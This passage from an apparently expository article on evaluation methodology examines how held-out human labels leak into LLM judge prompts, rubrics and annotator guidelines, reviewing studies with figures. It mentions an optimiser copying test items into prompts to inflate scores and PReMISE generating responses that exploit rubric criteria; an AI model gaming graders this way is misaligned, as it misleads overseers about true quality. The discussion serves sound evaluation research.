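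Mitra and Mahmud also checked whether GPT-5 had copied benchmark items into its prompts. They searched for shared eight-word sequences, as developers do with pretraining data. Sixteen of the 19 prompts, including two that GPT-5 had left unedited, shared none with the benchmark's files. The other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a true/false answer template.

Such a search would miss a test item retold with different names. The only safeguard against that was to instruct GPT-5 that changing "Linda and her editors" to "Sarah and her colleagues" is still copying, because the smaller model responds to the story and not to the names. The search would also miss anything in the hearsay procedure that is specific to the validation items, since the procedure contains no story. These prompts passed the overlap check and still gained 2.7 points less on test than on validation.

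### Pasting a held-out pair in as an example

A team might pick ten few-shot examples from the 50 pairs its judge got wrong in a held-out set of 200. If the judge then copies those ten labels from its prompt, measured agreement on the set rises by 5 points, even if the judge does no better on the other 190 pairs.

Leaving those ten pairs out of the score isn't enough if other held-out pairs resemble them. Suppose a labeller ranked nine responses to one prompt, which gives 36 pairs, and the team pastes one pair into the judge prompt, with a label showing that response A beat response B. Of the remaining 35 pairs, 14 contain either A or B, and the label partly reveals their answers. Three rankings of A, B and some third response C are consistent with A beating B. A beats C in two of them, and C beats B in two. With no other information, A therefore has a two-in-three chance of beating C, and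 C has the same chance of beating B. A judge that relied only on the label would get about 67% of those 14 pairs right, instead of the 50% expected from random guessing.

The other 21 pairs share only the prompt, but the example can help the judge with them too. If people preferred the four-sentence message about the boiler to the five-paragraph letter, they probably preferred other short messages to other long letters for that tenant. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, deliberately used this effect and measured the results. When judges saw human annotations of other responses to the same prompt, any two of the four judge models agreed more closely with each other. The judges also came closer to the researchers' own labels on a set of 60 responses. This is sensible if the judge will score new responses to those same prompts. If it will score responses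 to new prompts, the team needs to remove every pair that shares a prompt with a few-shot example before measuring agreement. The medical-visit project described earlier made a similar mistake with recordings of the same patient.

The largest effect in this literature comes from a side experiment by Mitra and Mahmud. Using an earlier version of their program, they tuned a hearsay prompt with 30 training items and tested it on 64 others. Accuracy on the 64 rose from 68.8% (44 correct) to 73.4% (47 correct). When they repeated the tuning but gave the optimiser the 64 test items as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3% (61 correct).

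The optimiser could use the items in any way, so the result combines the effects of any items it copied, paraphrased or turned into rules. Some of the 14 extra correct answers could also reflect real learning, since the optimiser had 94 labelled items to learn from instead of 30. Only fresh hearsay questions could show how much. The later hearsay runs suggest it wasn't much, because GPT-5 worked with 25 items and parts of another 25, and the test score moved by only one item in either direction. Still, this was a single run of an early version.

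Copying answers into a prompt doesn't always help. In the citation experiment by Lumer and colleagues, the optimiser filled nearly half of the winning prompts with training questions and their answers, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". The prompts raised the score on those 24 training questions by 0.090, hardly more than the 0.079 on unfamiliar topics. On new questions about the training topics, the gain was smaller for topics that appeared in the copied material (0.071) than for those that didn't (0.154).

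The two experiments probably had different results because they were scored differently. The citation agent answered 92% of the training questions correctly with either the old or the new prompts, and most of the remaining score depended on the quality of its citations, so knowing an answer in advance could add little to its score. The hearsay task was scored only on the answer, as is a judge choosing between two responses, so the judge's few-shot examples are likely to behave more like the hearsay items.

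Keeping the examples separate from the test pairs solves this problem, but when labels are scarce it leaves few pairs to test on. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 samples with human scores, drawing few-shot examples from 20 and checking the judge on the other 10. On those 10, the judge's alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Each criterion was scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so this gain is equivalent to the judge moving about half a point closer on each criterion, in total across the ten samples. The split was sound, but ten samples are too few to show whether the examples helped.

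### A judge prompt tuned on 540 human labels

The experiment by Kochelka and colleagues is closer to the case of a human holdout set, because it used human labels to tune a judge prompt. The judge rated sentences from 1 to 5 for how faithfully they expressed a given list of facts. The researchers labelled 540 sentences themselves and repeatedly revised the prompt to bring the ratings of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, closer to their own. After freezing the prompt, they labelled another 108 sentences. They then gave the prompt to DeepSeek and three other models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

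They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. For a judge that picks between two responses, ordinary kappa is $(p - c)/(1 - c)$, where $p$ is the agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each response wins half the time, a judge with 75% agreement has a kappa of 0.5. For a five-point scale, the weighted version is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}},$$

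where $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the human scored $i$ and the judge scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if someone shuffled the judge's scores at random among the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a 1 where the human gave a 5 costs 16 times as much as a 4 would.

| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 held-out items | Exact match, tuning | Exact match, held-out |
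|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low effort) | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low effort) | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

*Agreement with human labels under the same judge prompt, from Kochelka and colleagues.*

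DeepSeek's kappa fell by 0.205 while the others barely moved or rose. Kochelka and colleagues suggest that this reflects overfitting and weak generalisation.

The other judges read the same prompt, and their results held steady. If the prompt had contained a lot of information specific to the 540 tuning sentences, their agreement should have fallen on the held-out items too. The prompt does include some very particular rules, such as one capping the score of a sentence that repeats a clause at least ten times. Seven of its eight worked examples end in full marks, so they look like corrections for a judge that was too strict. Even if all eight came from the tuning sample, they would make up only 1.5% of it. That leaves overfitting to DeepSeek's own quirks, since the researchers tuned the wording against DeepSeek's ratings alone.

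That fit would have to be very large to explain the whole fall. If we treat kappa like a correlation, its standard error is about 0.03 on 540 items, so even choosing the best of 50 unrelated prompts would inflate it by only about 0.07. The researchers also read the items, which could have inflated kappa further, but the other judges' results suggest that little of what the researchers learned was specific to those sentences.

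Chance could explain some of the rest. On 108 items the standard error of kappa is about 0.08, so the fall is a little over two standard errors. DeepSeek's exact matches fell by 6.7 points, only about 1.3 standard errors. Kappa is also sensitive to a few extreme errors. By a rough calculation, six or seven sentences that DeepSeek scored 1 and the human scored 5, or the reverse, would lower it by 0.2. Such errors are likely because, under the prompt, the judge must give a 1 to any sentence in the wrong language. Most of the four-point disagreements between DeepSeek and Kimi involved Upper Sorbian, a small language related to Czech, which supplied a quarter of the sentences.

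The sampling may also have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. The researchers chose sentences partly by the scores DeepSeek had given them under an early version of the prompt. For the tuning sample, they wanted five sentences scored 1, five scored 2 to 4 and five scored 5 for each of 36 combinations of language, type of fact and model size. Scores of 1 were rare, so they found only 66 of the 180 they wanted, which made up 12% of the sample. The held-out sample needed just one sentence of each kind per combination, so it probably contains a larger share of sentences that DeepSeek had scored 1. Some of those scores were presumably much too low, and if DeepSeek repeated them under the final prompt, its agreement would fall on the held-out sample but the other judges' would not.

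Random variation between runs matters less. In two runs with the same prompt on the 540 items, DeepSeek's kappa was 0.592 and then 0.568. The fall therefore probably has several causes, and this experiment can't show how much of it is due to overfitting.

The held-out labels were still useful, since they helped persuade the researchers to make Kimi their main judge. That choice changed their findings on whether models express facts less faithfully when the facts are false. The drop in faithfulness was 0.177 points on the five-point scale with DeepSeek's ratings and 0.049 with Kimi's.

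A tuned judge prompt doesn't always do worse on new items. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for flattery in long conversations, used prompts that its developers had tuned for two judge models. They measured the overlap between the rules each judge cited and the rules people cited, on a scale from 0 to 1. From the validation set to the test set, the overlap rose from 0.680 to 0.773 for a Gemini model and from 0.670 to 0.705 for a GLM model. On a second version of the measure, Gemini's overlap rose again and GLM's fell slightly, from 0.312 to 0.278. The developers warn that agreement with people may be lower when other models run the prompts. In the experiment with DeepSeek, however, agreement was higher for every other model than for the one used for tuning.

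### Grader accuracy measured on the tuning set

Sometimes the only accuracy figure for a judge comes from the items used to tune it. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) is a well-documented case. It breaks the company's safety policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains an apology or judgmental language. A language model with a few-shot prompt, called a grader, answers the questions, and its answers form part of the training reward.

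The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts, and called them the Gold set. They reported the grader's accuracy on the same set, 93.6% for the largest model, and also used the set to choose the thresholds that turned the grader's probabilities into yes or no. The paper openly describes the Gold set as data for prompt tuning. But the researchers also used the grader to evaluate the trained models. They acknowledged that its errors might then affect both training and evaluation, and offered its accuracy on the Gold set as reassurance.

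The evidence that the method works doesn't depend on the 93.6%, which is a tuning score and probably somewhat too high as an estimate of the grader's accuracy on new responses. Researchers on the team also rated the final models' responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. On a combined measure of safety and willingness to help, they gave 97.1 to the model trained with the rules, 95.8 to a model trained only to be helpful and 91.7 to one trained with human safety labels. The grader's scores, on a different set of prompts, put the three models in the same order.

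## Writing and learning rubrics from held-out preferences

The yes-or-no questions that OpenAI's grader answered amount to a rubric. Rubrics need separate treatment from the rest of a judge prompt because their criteria are explicit and people can reuse them with other judges. A criterion fitted to the held-out pairs keeps that fit when the team changes models, unlike a prompt fitted to one model's quirks, as the DeepSeek prompt may have been.

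Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had three language models write rubrics and gave them to several judges. Every rubric made every judge more accurate. One written by the open model Qwen3-32B raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test for judges and reward models, by 7 points. They also trained a small model on preference labels from a judge that used a rubric, and the small model's style-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 42.8% to 57.0%. The rubrics came from separate training pairs, so no holdout data leaked into them. If the pairs had come from a holdout set, the rubrics would have passed information about it to several judges and the small model.

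### From one disputed pair to a criterion

Suppose a user asks what can replace buttermilk in pancakes. Response A describes six substitutes and the chemistry behind each. Response B tells the user to stir a tablespoon of lemon juice into a cup of milk and wait five minutes. The human label is B, but the judge picked A. The team could add any of these criteria:

- **General:** "Gives a usable answer before any background."
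- **Narrow:** "For ingredient substitutions, recommends one substitute and gives quantities."
- **Restatement:** "Recommends milk with lemon juice instead of listing several substitutes."

Each of them corrects the verdict on this pair, which raises agreement on a set of 200 pairs by half a percentage point. The restatement adds nothing more, on this set or any other, because hardly any other prompt is about buttermilk. The narrow criterion might also help with a few cooking questions. The general criterion affects many pairs, so its effect on measured agreement depends mostly on pairs that weren't used to come up with it.

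The general criterion may still be wrong. The labeller may have preferred B because it was shorter or because it gave quantities, and one label isn't enough to determine which. If the team tests each explanation on the rest of the holdout set and keeps the best, it is again choosing criteria by their holdout scores.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports two real cases from a system that turns company policies into rules for reviewing contracts. In one, reviewers disagreed with a rule's warning, and the developers simplified the rule, then tested it on the disputed clause and several other kinds. In the other, the rule had worked as written, and the developers left it alone because a change might have made it too narrow for future contracts.

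Programs can also be made to generalise from feedback before they edit a prompt. *AgentGrad* (2026), which presents a method for tuning the prompts of several cooperating AI agents, checks how well this works. A language model found material from the correct answers in 112 of 973 pieces of feedback on single examples, but in none of the 312 general lessons that the program distilled from such feedback. Even so, 3 of the 48 final prompts contained material specific to particular examples, possibly because the program had also seen worked examples. Generalising removes an answer's wording, but the answer can still influence which lesson the program draws.

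### How Auto-Rubric learns criteria from pairs

The method of Xie and colleagues, called Auto-Rubric, automates the step from pair to criterion:

1. Draw a batch of ten preference pairs.
2. For each pair, show a language model both responses and the label, and ask for criteria that explain the label.
3. Give the judge these criteria and check whether it now picks the preferred response. If it doesn't, send the failure back to the model and ask for better criteria, up to ten times.
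4. Add the new criteria to the existing ones and compress them into a smaller core set.
5. Repeat with another batch until new criteria add almost nothing.

The main run stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a language model then organised under five broad themes.

Steps 2 and 3 use the labels. On human-labelled pairs, the judge picked the preferred response 86.1% of the time at first and 95.8% after the rounds of revision. A language model can evidently find a reason for nearly any label, presumably including mistaken ones. When other researchers later tested Auto-Rubric on new pairs, judges agreed with the labels only about 69% of the time. The 95.8% and 69% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for criteria written separately for each pair, the second is for a shared rubric, and the judges and data were different. But they show why a criterion's success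 on the pair it was written from is such weak evidence.

The compression step converts each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning. For a set $R$ of criteria whose vectors form the columns of a matrix $E$, it computes

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\right),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of criteria and $\varepsilon$ is set to 0.5. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the score at 0.80, while adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning (a vector at right angles) raises it to 1.10. The program repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the score most.

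This calculation doesn't use the labels, so it can't fit them any more closely. But it favours unusual criteria over ones that many pairs suggest, so it can favour a criterion that restates the details of one odd case. Xie and colleagues argue that such details have some value because they give the judge concrete cases to reason from by analogy.

They also ran the whole procedure five times on different samples of pairs. Accuracy on each public benchmark had a standard deviation of less than half a point, so the choice of pairs made little difference there. This is reassuring about the rubrics' quality, but it doesn't show how much a rubric would inflate agreement on the pairs it came from. A team that ran Auto-Rubric on 70 of its 200 held-out pairs could still test the result on the other 130, provided those 130 shared no prompts with the 70 and the team had not used them in any other way.

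### Pruning a rubric by its test results

Xie and colleagues define three measures of a criterion's usefulness. Let the judge score $N$ test pairs using criterion $j$ alone, with each result being correct, wrong or a tie. Then

$$\text{coverage}_j = \frac{\text{correct}+\text{wrong}}{N}, \qquad \text{precision}_j = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{wrong}}.$$

The third measure, contribution, is the accuracy of the full rubric minus its accuracy without criterion $j$.

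They computed these measures for the five themes on a held-out test set. Clarity and structure had 98% coverage, 65% precision and a contribution of 7.1 points. The theme of keeping to the tone and context of a story or conversation had the lowest coverage, 72%, and the highest precision, 68%. They used the figures only to describe the finished rubric, which does no harm.

If a team then deletes the criteria with poor figures, the test set has helped to choose the rubric, and the rubric's accuracy on it will be too high. Suppose ten useless criteria each change the verdict on a different ten of the 200 pairs, and each change is as likely to spoil a verdict as to correct one. By luck, some of the criteria will do more harm than good on the test pairs. Deleting those raises measured agreement by about 6 points on average, without making the judge any better on new pairs.

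Precision can also make the wrong criterion look good. The buttermilk restatement decides only one pair in the holdout set and gets it right, so its precision is 100%. Its coverage is only 0.5%, so the problem is clear to anyone who checks both metrics, but not to someone who checks precision alone.

Pruning does work when accuracy is measured on other data. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) learned rubrics from 1,000 pairs in each of four preference datasets and measured accuracy on a separate 3,000 from each. Some of their criteria often told two responses apart but didn't favour the one people preferred. For example, many pairs differ in length, but people may prefer the longer response only about half the time. So they checked each criterion against the original 1,000 labels and dropped those that too rarely favoured the preferred response. Average accuracy on the separate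 pairs rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, and because those pairs weren't used for pruning, selection doesn't explain the improvement.

### How often criteria apply

To help reveal narrow criteria, *PReMISE* also measures applicability, the average share of a rubric's criteria that are relevant to a prompt. Roy and colleagues computed it on prompts from the dataset that supplied the pairs and on prompts from elsewhere. The difference shows how specific a rubric is to its source.

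On one dataset, 58% of the criteria in the *PReMISE* rubric applied to a typical prompt from the source, about 7.5 points more than for outside prompts. For a four-criterion rubric from another method, the share was 82% for source prompts and even higher for outside prompts, which suggests that its criteria were generic. Only 3% of Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to a typical prompt. This is far below the coverage Xie and colleagues reported, probably because they measured five broad themes, whereas Roy and colleagues measured 20 separate criteria.

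The two methods also treat rare criteria differently. Roy and colleagues merged 3,151 candidate criteria from this dataset into 711, kept the 40 that each combined at least ten candidates, and chose the final 20 from those. A criterion that merely restated a single preference pair would be unlikely to pass this filter.

Auto-Rubric's criteria were sparse, but judges using them still averaged 68.7% accuracy, the highest for any rubric in the comparison. Most of the other rubrics were within about a point. Presumably a judge decides without the rubric when no criterion applies.

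A gap in applicability is not evidence of leakage either, because a rubric for medical questions should apply more often to medical prompts than to requests for poems. To look for overfitting, a team would have to compare the pairs the criteria were drawn from with fresh pairs of the same kind.

### An acceptance set used round after round

A common safeguard is to write revisions using one set of examples and accept them only if they do well on another. *RuleChef* (2026) does this in a tool that has a language model write rules for classifying text and extracting information from it. The model sees only training examples when it writes a new rule, and the tool keeps or rejects the rule based on its results on a development set. Without this check, the model drifted towards rules that fitted the failures in the prompt.

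*PReMISE* uses an acceptance step to make criteria harder to exploit. One language model writes responses that should score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and a second checks whether they violate it. A third proposes new wording, such as a cap on the score or a condition for when the criterion applies. The program accepts the wording only if successful exploits become rarer on a held-out development split and agreement between judges doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance. This reduced the rate of successful exploits from 46.4% to 36.0%.

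In that version of the experiment, the tolerance was zero, so no accepted revision could have lowered agreement between judges on the development split. In the final results, however, agreement fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. The drop may be noise, but it could also have occurred because some revisions passed only by happening to do well on the development split.

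This kind of luck accumulates when a team keeps using the same acceptance set. Suppose each proposed revision changes the verdict on a different random 10% of 200 pairs and has no effect on true agreement, and the team keeps it if it raises the score. By a rough calculation, ten proposals would inflate measured agreement by about 5 points and twenty by 7 or 8. The growth slows because a judge with an inflated score has more lucky verdicts that the next revision can reverse. With 3,000 pairs, ten proposals would add a little over 1 point.

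To get a fair estimate, a team needs a third set that it doesn't use to decide which revisions to accept. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to learn rubrics from experts' comments on drafts. A language model writes a first rubric from the training comments. Another model uses the rubric to predict what an expert would write about a given passage, and a judge scores the match with the real comment from 0 to 10. The refining model then receives each mismatch, along with the criteria behind the prediction, and rewrites the rubric. Validation documents are used for selection, and test documents only for the final evaluation. All the comments on one document stay in the same set.

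That last precaution matters because each criterion includes example passages with the experts' comments. If those passages came from held-out documents, the rubric would leak answers just as a few-shot example copied from the holdout set would.

On the test documents, the average score over nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after refinement. Refinement slightly lowered the score on two tasks. Most of the improvement came from the first draft, which didn't require the validation set, so a team with few human labels may lose little by skipping refinement.

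### A refinement round that used held-out errors

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records in unusual detail what can happen over many rounds. Its system handles appeals over damaged parcels for a large Chinese delivery company, following written rules to approve or reject each appeal and assign it to a category.

In each round, the system applies the rules to a batch of cases, and the researchers compare its decisions with those of human auditors. They sort the errors by cause: no rule covered the case, a rule was wrong, or two rules conflicted. They write a single patch for errors with the same cause, which reduces the number of edits that might break something else. An automated version then reruns the previous batch of 15 cases and undoes the patches if accuracy falls by more than 2%. One extra error in 15 cases is enough to trigger this.

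Grouping the errors didn't prevent every narrow rule. In round 3 the researchers added a rule to reject an appeal if the file showed a code for shared liability. The rule fitted the errors they had seen, but accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on the new cases in round 5. The rule failed because the system displayed the current code, which the auditor might have just changed while granting the appeal. The researchers replaced it with a rule based on what the auditor wrote. They found the mistake because every round used 10 to 20 fresh cases.

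After eight rounds, they compared the rules with the first draft on the pool of cases used for refinement and on a small separate set.

| Decision | Rules | 111 refinement cases | 40 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | First draft | 69.2% | 76.4% |
| Approve or reject | After eight rounds | 78.9% | 75.1% |
| Category | First draft | 39.4% | 36.4% |
| Category | After eight rounds | 55.0% | 52.2% |

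*Average accuracy of five models, from Zha and colleagues.*

The gain of nearly 10 points on approving or rejecting appeals disappeared on the held-out cases, but the gain of about 16 points on categories remained in full. The category rules probably gave the models company conventions they couldn't have guessed. Forty cases are too few to show that the other rules made decisions worse, but someone who saw only the refinement cases would have greatly overestimated the benefit of those rules.

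Zha and colleagues also tried the method on 94 public questions about hearsay, from the benchmark that Mitra and Mahmud later used. They used 30 questions to find errors and set aside the other 64. They started with handwritten rules and refined them twice. Average accuracy for three models on the 64 questions rose from 83.9% to 84.9% and then to 92.2%.

The main text presents these as held-out results. Mitra and Mahmud point out that, according to an appendix, the first round also drew on the errors that one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, had made on the held-out questions. Opus had got seven of the 64 wrong with the handwritten rules. The second round built on the first, so neither of the later scores is a clean held-out result.

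Reading those errors affected scores differently by type of question. Five of the seven errors were on standard hearsay questions, where the new rules raised all three models to 18 correct out of 19. One of these rules, that statements about a speaker's state of mind still count as hearsay, reads like general legal doctrine. But the models applied the new rules too widely, and on 14 questions about statements offered for a purpose other than proving that they were true, Opus fell from 13 correct to 7.

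The second round fixed this by adding distinctions for collective protests, statements that damage a reputation, and similar situations. The appendix doesn't identify which questions revealed the problem. These distinctions could be sound law or close to restatements of particular questions.

The seven questions can't account for all of the improvement. Another model, Kimi K2.5, gained nine correct answers over the two rounds, so at least two came from the other 57 questions. Opus itself gained only two in total. But when a language model refined hearsay rules in a separate automated test, average accuracy fell from 74.9% to 72.7%. That test used different models and starting rules, so we can't tell from it what the 92.2% would have been without the held-out errors. The 92.2% is best read as a development score, and only fresh questions could confirm it.

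Zha and colleagues report a similar problem in the company's data more explicitly. They wrote several rules in response to patterns in 894 recent cases, and accuracy on those cases rose from 75.1% to 76.8%. Accuracy rose only from 77.0% to 77.3% on 1,462 cases that the rules could not have targeted. They describe the larger gain as partly in-sample and advise readers to rely on the smaller one. Some of the extra gain may be real, since the rules dealt with patterns that had only recently appeared.

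### Rubrics that change during training

Some rubrics keep changing while the policy trains on them. Whether they leak the holdout set depends on what informs the changes. In *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), that information comes from the policy's own outputs and a language-model judge.

The policy writes several responses to the same request, here for a video script, and the judge scores each one against a list of criteria. Training rewards a response for scoring above the group's average. If every response gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion doesn't affect the reward, so a language model replaces it with one based on a difference between the responses that the rest of the rubric doesn't capture. In the best version, the new criterion is whether a response avoids a flaw seen in the current outputs. On 596 separate requests with fixed criteria, this version scored 3.8 points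 higher out of 100 than training with fixed rubrics.

This loop uses no held-out human judgments, so the rubric can change thousands of times without using up a human holdout set. However, GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the final scripts, so a preference it has for certain scripts could have influenced both the training and the evaluation result. Tian and colleagues also collected blind human preferences, which supported the improvement.

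The same loop would leak if developers showed the language model a list of held-out pairs on which the judge disagreed with people. It would also leak, more slowly, if they used the judge's agreement with people on held-out pairs to decide which revised rubric to keep or when to stop revising. Developers have good reason to compare the judge with people, because a rubric revised using only a policy and a judge can drift away from what people prefer, but they can make that comparison on a development set instead.

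## Revising annotator guidelines after seeing failures

Information from a held-out pair takes longer to escape through annotator guidelines than through a rubric, because it first has to change people's labels and then go through a round of reward model training. The pair about the tenant's boiler could reach the reward model in six steps:

1. The team runs its current reward model on the 200 held-out pairs, and reviewers read the 50 or so disagreements with the human labels.
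2. They notice that in several of these, people preferred a short, practical message to a long, formal one. The guidelines don't mention this choice.
3. They add a clause saying that brevity matters more than legal detail in everyday correspondence, perhaps with an example.
4. Labellers apply the new guidelines to 5,000 new pairs. If a tenth of these involve everyday correspondence, the clause bears on 500 labels.
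5. A new reward model trains on the 5,000 pairs and learns to give short messages higher scores.
6. The team tests it on the same 200 held-out pairs, and agreement goes up.

As with a rubric, a search for copied phrases will find nothing. The people who run the final test may not know where the clause came from, especially if an outside company did the labelling weeks later.

However, the number of new labels doesn't increase how much information leaks. If the labellers never saw the held-out pairs, the reward model can depend on those pairs only through the clause. If the team had picked the clause from 1,000 candidates written in advance, the counting argument would give the same 16-point margin as for a line in a judge prompt, whether the clause affected 500 new labels or 5 million. More labels make the reward model follow the clause more reliably.

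### How far instructions shape the data

This route matters only if instructions affect annotators' work. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding datasets, most of them consisting of questions that paid workers wrote after reading instructions and a few examples. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's examples appeared in 72.7% of those examples and 60.5% of the collected instances. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples and 59% of the workers' questions started with "What is the name" or a close variant.

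A pattern could be common simply because it suits the task. To check this, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with or without examples. For questions about how long events last, 68% followed the "how long" pattern when the instructions included examples and 38% when they didn't. For the "What is the name" pattern, the figures were 32% and 8%. Both differences are large, though the figures are rough because so few people took part. Since 38% of the duration questions followed the "how long" pattern even without examples, some of that pattern in the original data would have been there anyway.

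The patterns were about as common in the test data (62%) as in the training data (59%), which made the models look better than they were. After training on the full datasets, smaller models averaged 56.4 out of 100 on test questions that followed the patterns and 52.4 on the others, while larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4. When the same instructions shape both training and test data, test scores don't show how much a model relies on patterns that came from the instructions.

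We can't apply these percentages directly to preference labels, because the students wrote text, while a labeller only chooses between two existing responses and can't copy an opening phrase. A labeller might still learn a superficial rule from a worked example, such as "the shorter one wins", but the experiment didn't test this.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) is closer to the case of preference labels, because its participants made judgments. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a task for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The share of posts labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on the labels. Because the assignment was random, the task design probably caused these differences. But changing the design of a task isn't the same as adding a clause to written guidelines.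 *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that guidelines with different levels of detail produce significantly different labels, and that more detail doesn't necessarily help. It also notes that earlier studies hadn't kept the texts, interface and labellers the same to isolate the effect of the definition.

Together, these results make it very likely that a new clause will change preference labels, but they don't show by how much. None of the experiments covers every step from a held-out disagreement to a reward model.

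Teams also have good reason to write clear guidelines. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially on every benchmark when their preference data were well structured, verified and based on clear annotation protocols. When the developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. A team that changes its guidelines halfway through a project risks creating such a mixture, so it may want to relabel its older pairs.

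### Relabelling the holdout set

*Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, 2023) advises that anyone who changes the guidelines late in a project will have to correct all the data labelled earlier. This is sensible for training data, but relabelling a holdout set changes what the set measures.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of the 200 held-out pairs consist of everyday messages, one much shorter than the other. Without a guideline on length, people prefer the shorter message exactly half the time, but in this sample they happened to prefer it in 13 of the 20 pairs. The chance of getting 13 or more is about 13%. The old reward model always picks the longer message. The team adds the clause on brevity, labellers always follow it, and the new reward model always picks the shorter message.

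| Pairs and labels used for the check | Old reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, original labels | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Held-out pairs, relabelled under the new guidelines | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Fresh pairs, old guidelines | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Fresh pairs, new guidelines | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

*Expected agreement on everyday messages in the invented example.*

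When the original labels are used, agreement on the full set of 200 rises by 3 points. The leak accounts for the entire rise, as agreement does not improve on fresh pairs labelled under the old guidelines.

If the team instead relabels the holdout set under the new guidelines, it gets the same result in this simplified case as it would from fresh pairs labelled under those guidelines. The relabelled set therefore measures how well a reward model follows the new guidelines. But it doesn't measure whether people wanted the new rule, and here they had no preference either way. If the team compares the old model's score on the old labels with the new model's score on the new labels, it will report a gain of 6.5 points that combines a change in the model with a change in the standard. The team could separate the two by keeping both sets of labels and scoring both models on each.

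A relabelled holdout set is also likely to give scores that are somewhat too high. The team wrote the clause to settle these particular pairs, so it probably settles them more clearly than it would settle new ones. Stollenwerk suggests giving difficult cases a definite label while revising the guidelines, using them as examples for labellers, and possibly adding them to the final dataset. If that dataset includes the holdout set, some holdout labels are copies of answers in the guidelines.

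Whether to relabel the holdout set depends on what the set is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes prescriptive labelling, where whoever writes the guidelines chooses one belief and asks every labeller to apply it. A set that records the developers' policy should change when the policy changes. But if the set is meant to record what people prefer when nobody tells them what to value, relabelling it under a new policy destroys the evidence that could have shown that the policy was mistaken.

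Consistent relabelling does not show that the clause is right either. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which is about labels from language models, explains that repeating one task design shows only whether that design gives the same labels again. To find out whether the labels depend on the design, researchers have to change the design and keep the items the same. The same reasoning applies to human annotators, who may all follow a bad instruction faithfully.

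### Criteria drift

Guidelines often change because the people who wrote them didn't know what they wanted until they saw some responses. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what the criteria should be.

They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic pass/fail checks for a language model's outputs. The tool suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best match those marks. Nine people who had built products with language models each used it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Their task was to create checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

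Criteria drifted in two ways. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into the company name "Nike", and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

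Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since these depended partly on what the model produced, and a new model will produce something else. The interviews are convincing evidence that criteria drift early on, but much weaker evidence that the drift never stops, because the sessions were short and few participants had time for a second round. The participants were also working out their own criteria, not writing guidelines for other people. Later tools nevertheless build on the finding, including the scoring tool Attune in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026).

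The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or people may have lowered their standards to suit the model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that helps distinguish these explanations. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten members of the public wrote criteria for responses to three prompts in nutrition or maths teaching. They first wrote criteria after seeing only the prompt, then revised them after reading three model responses.

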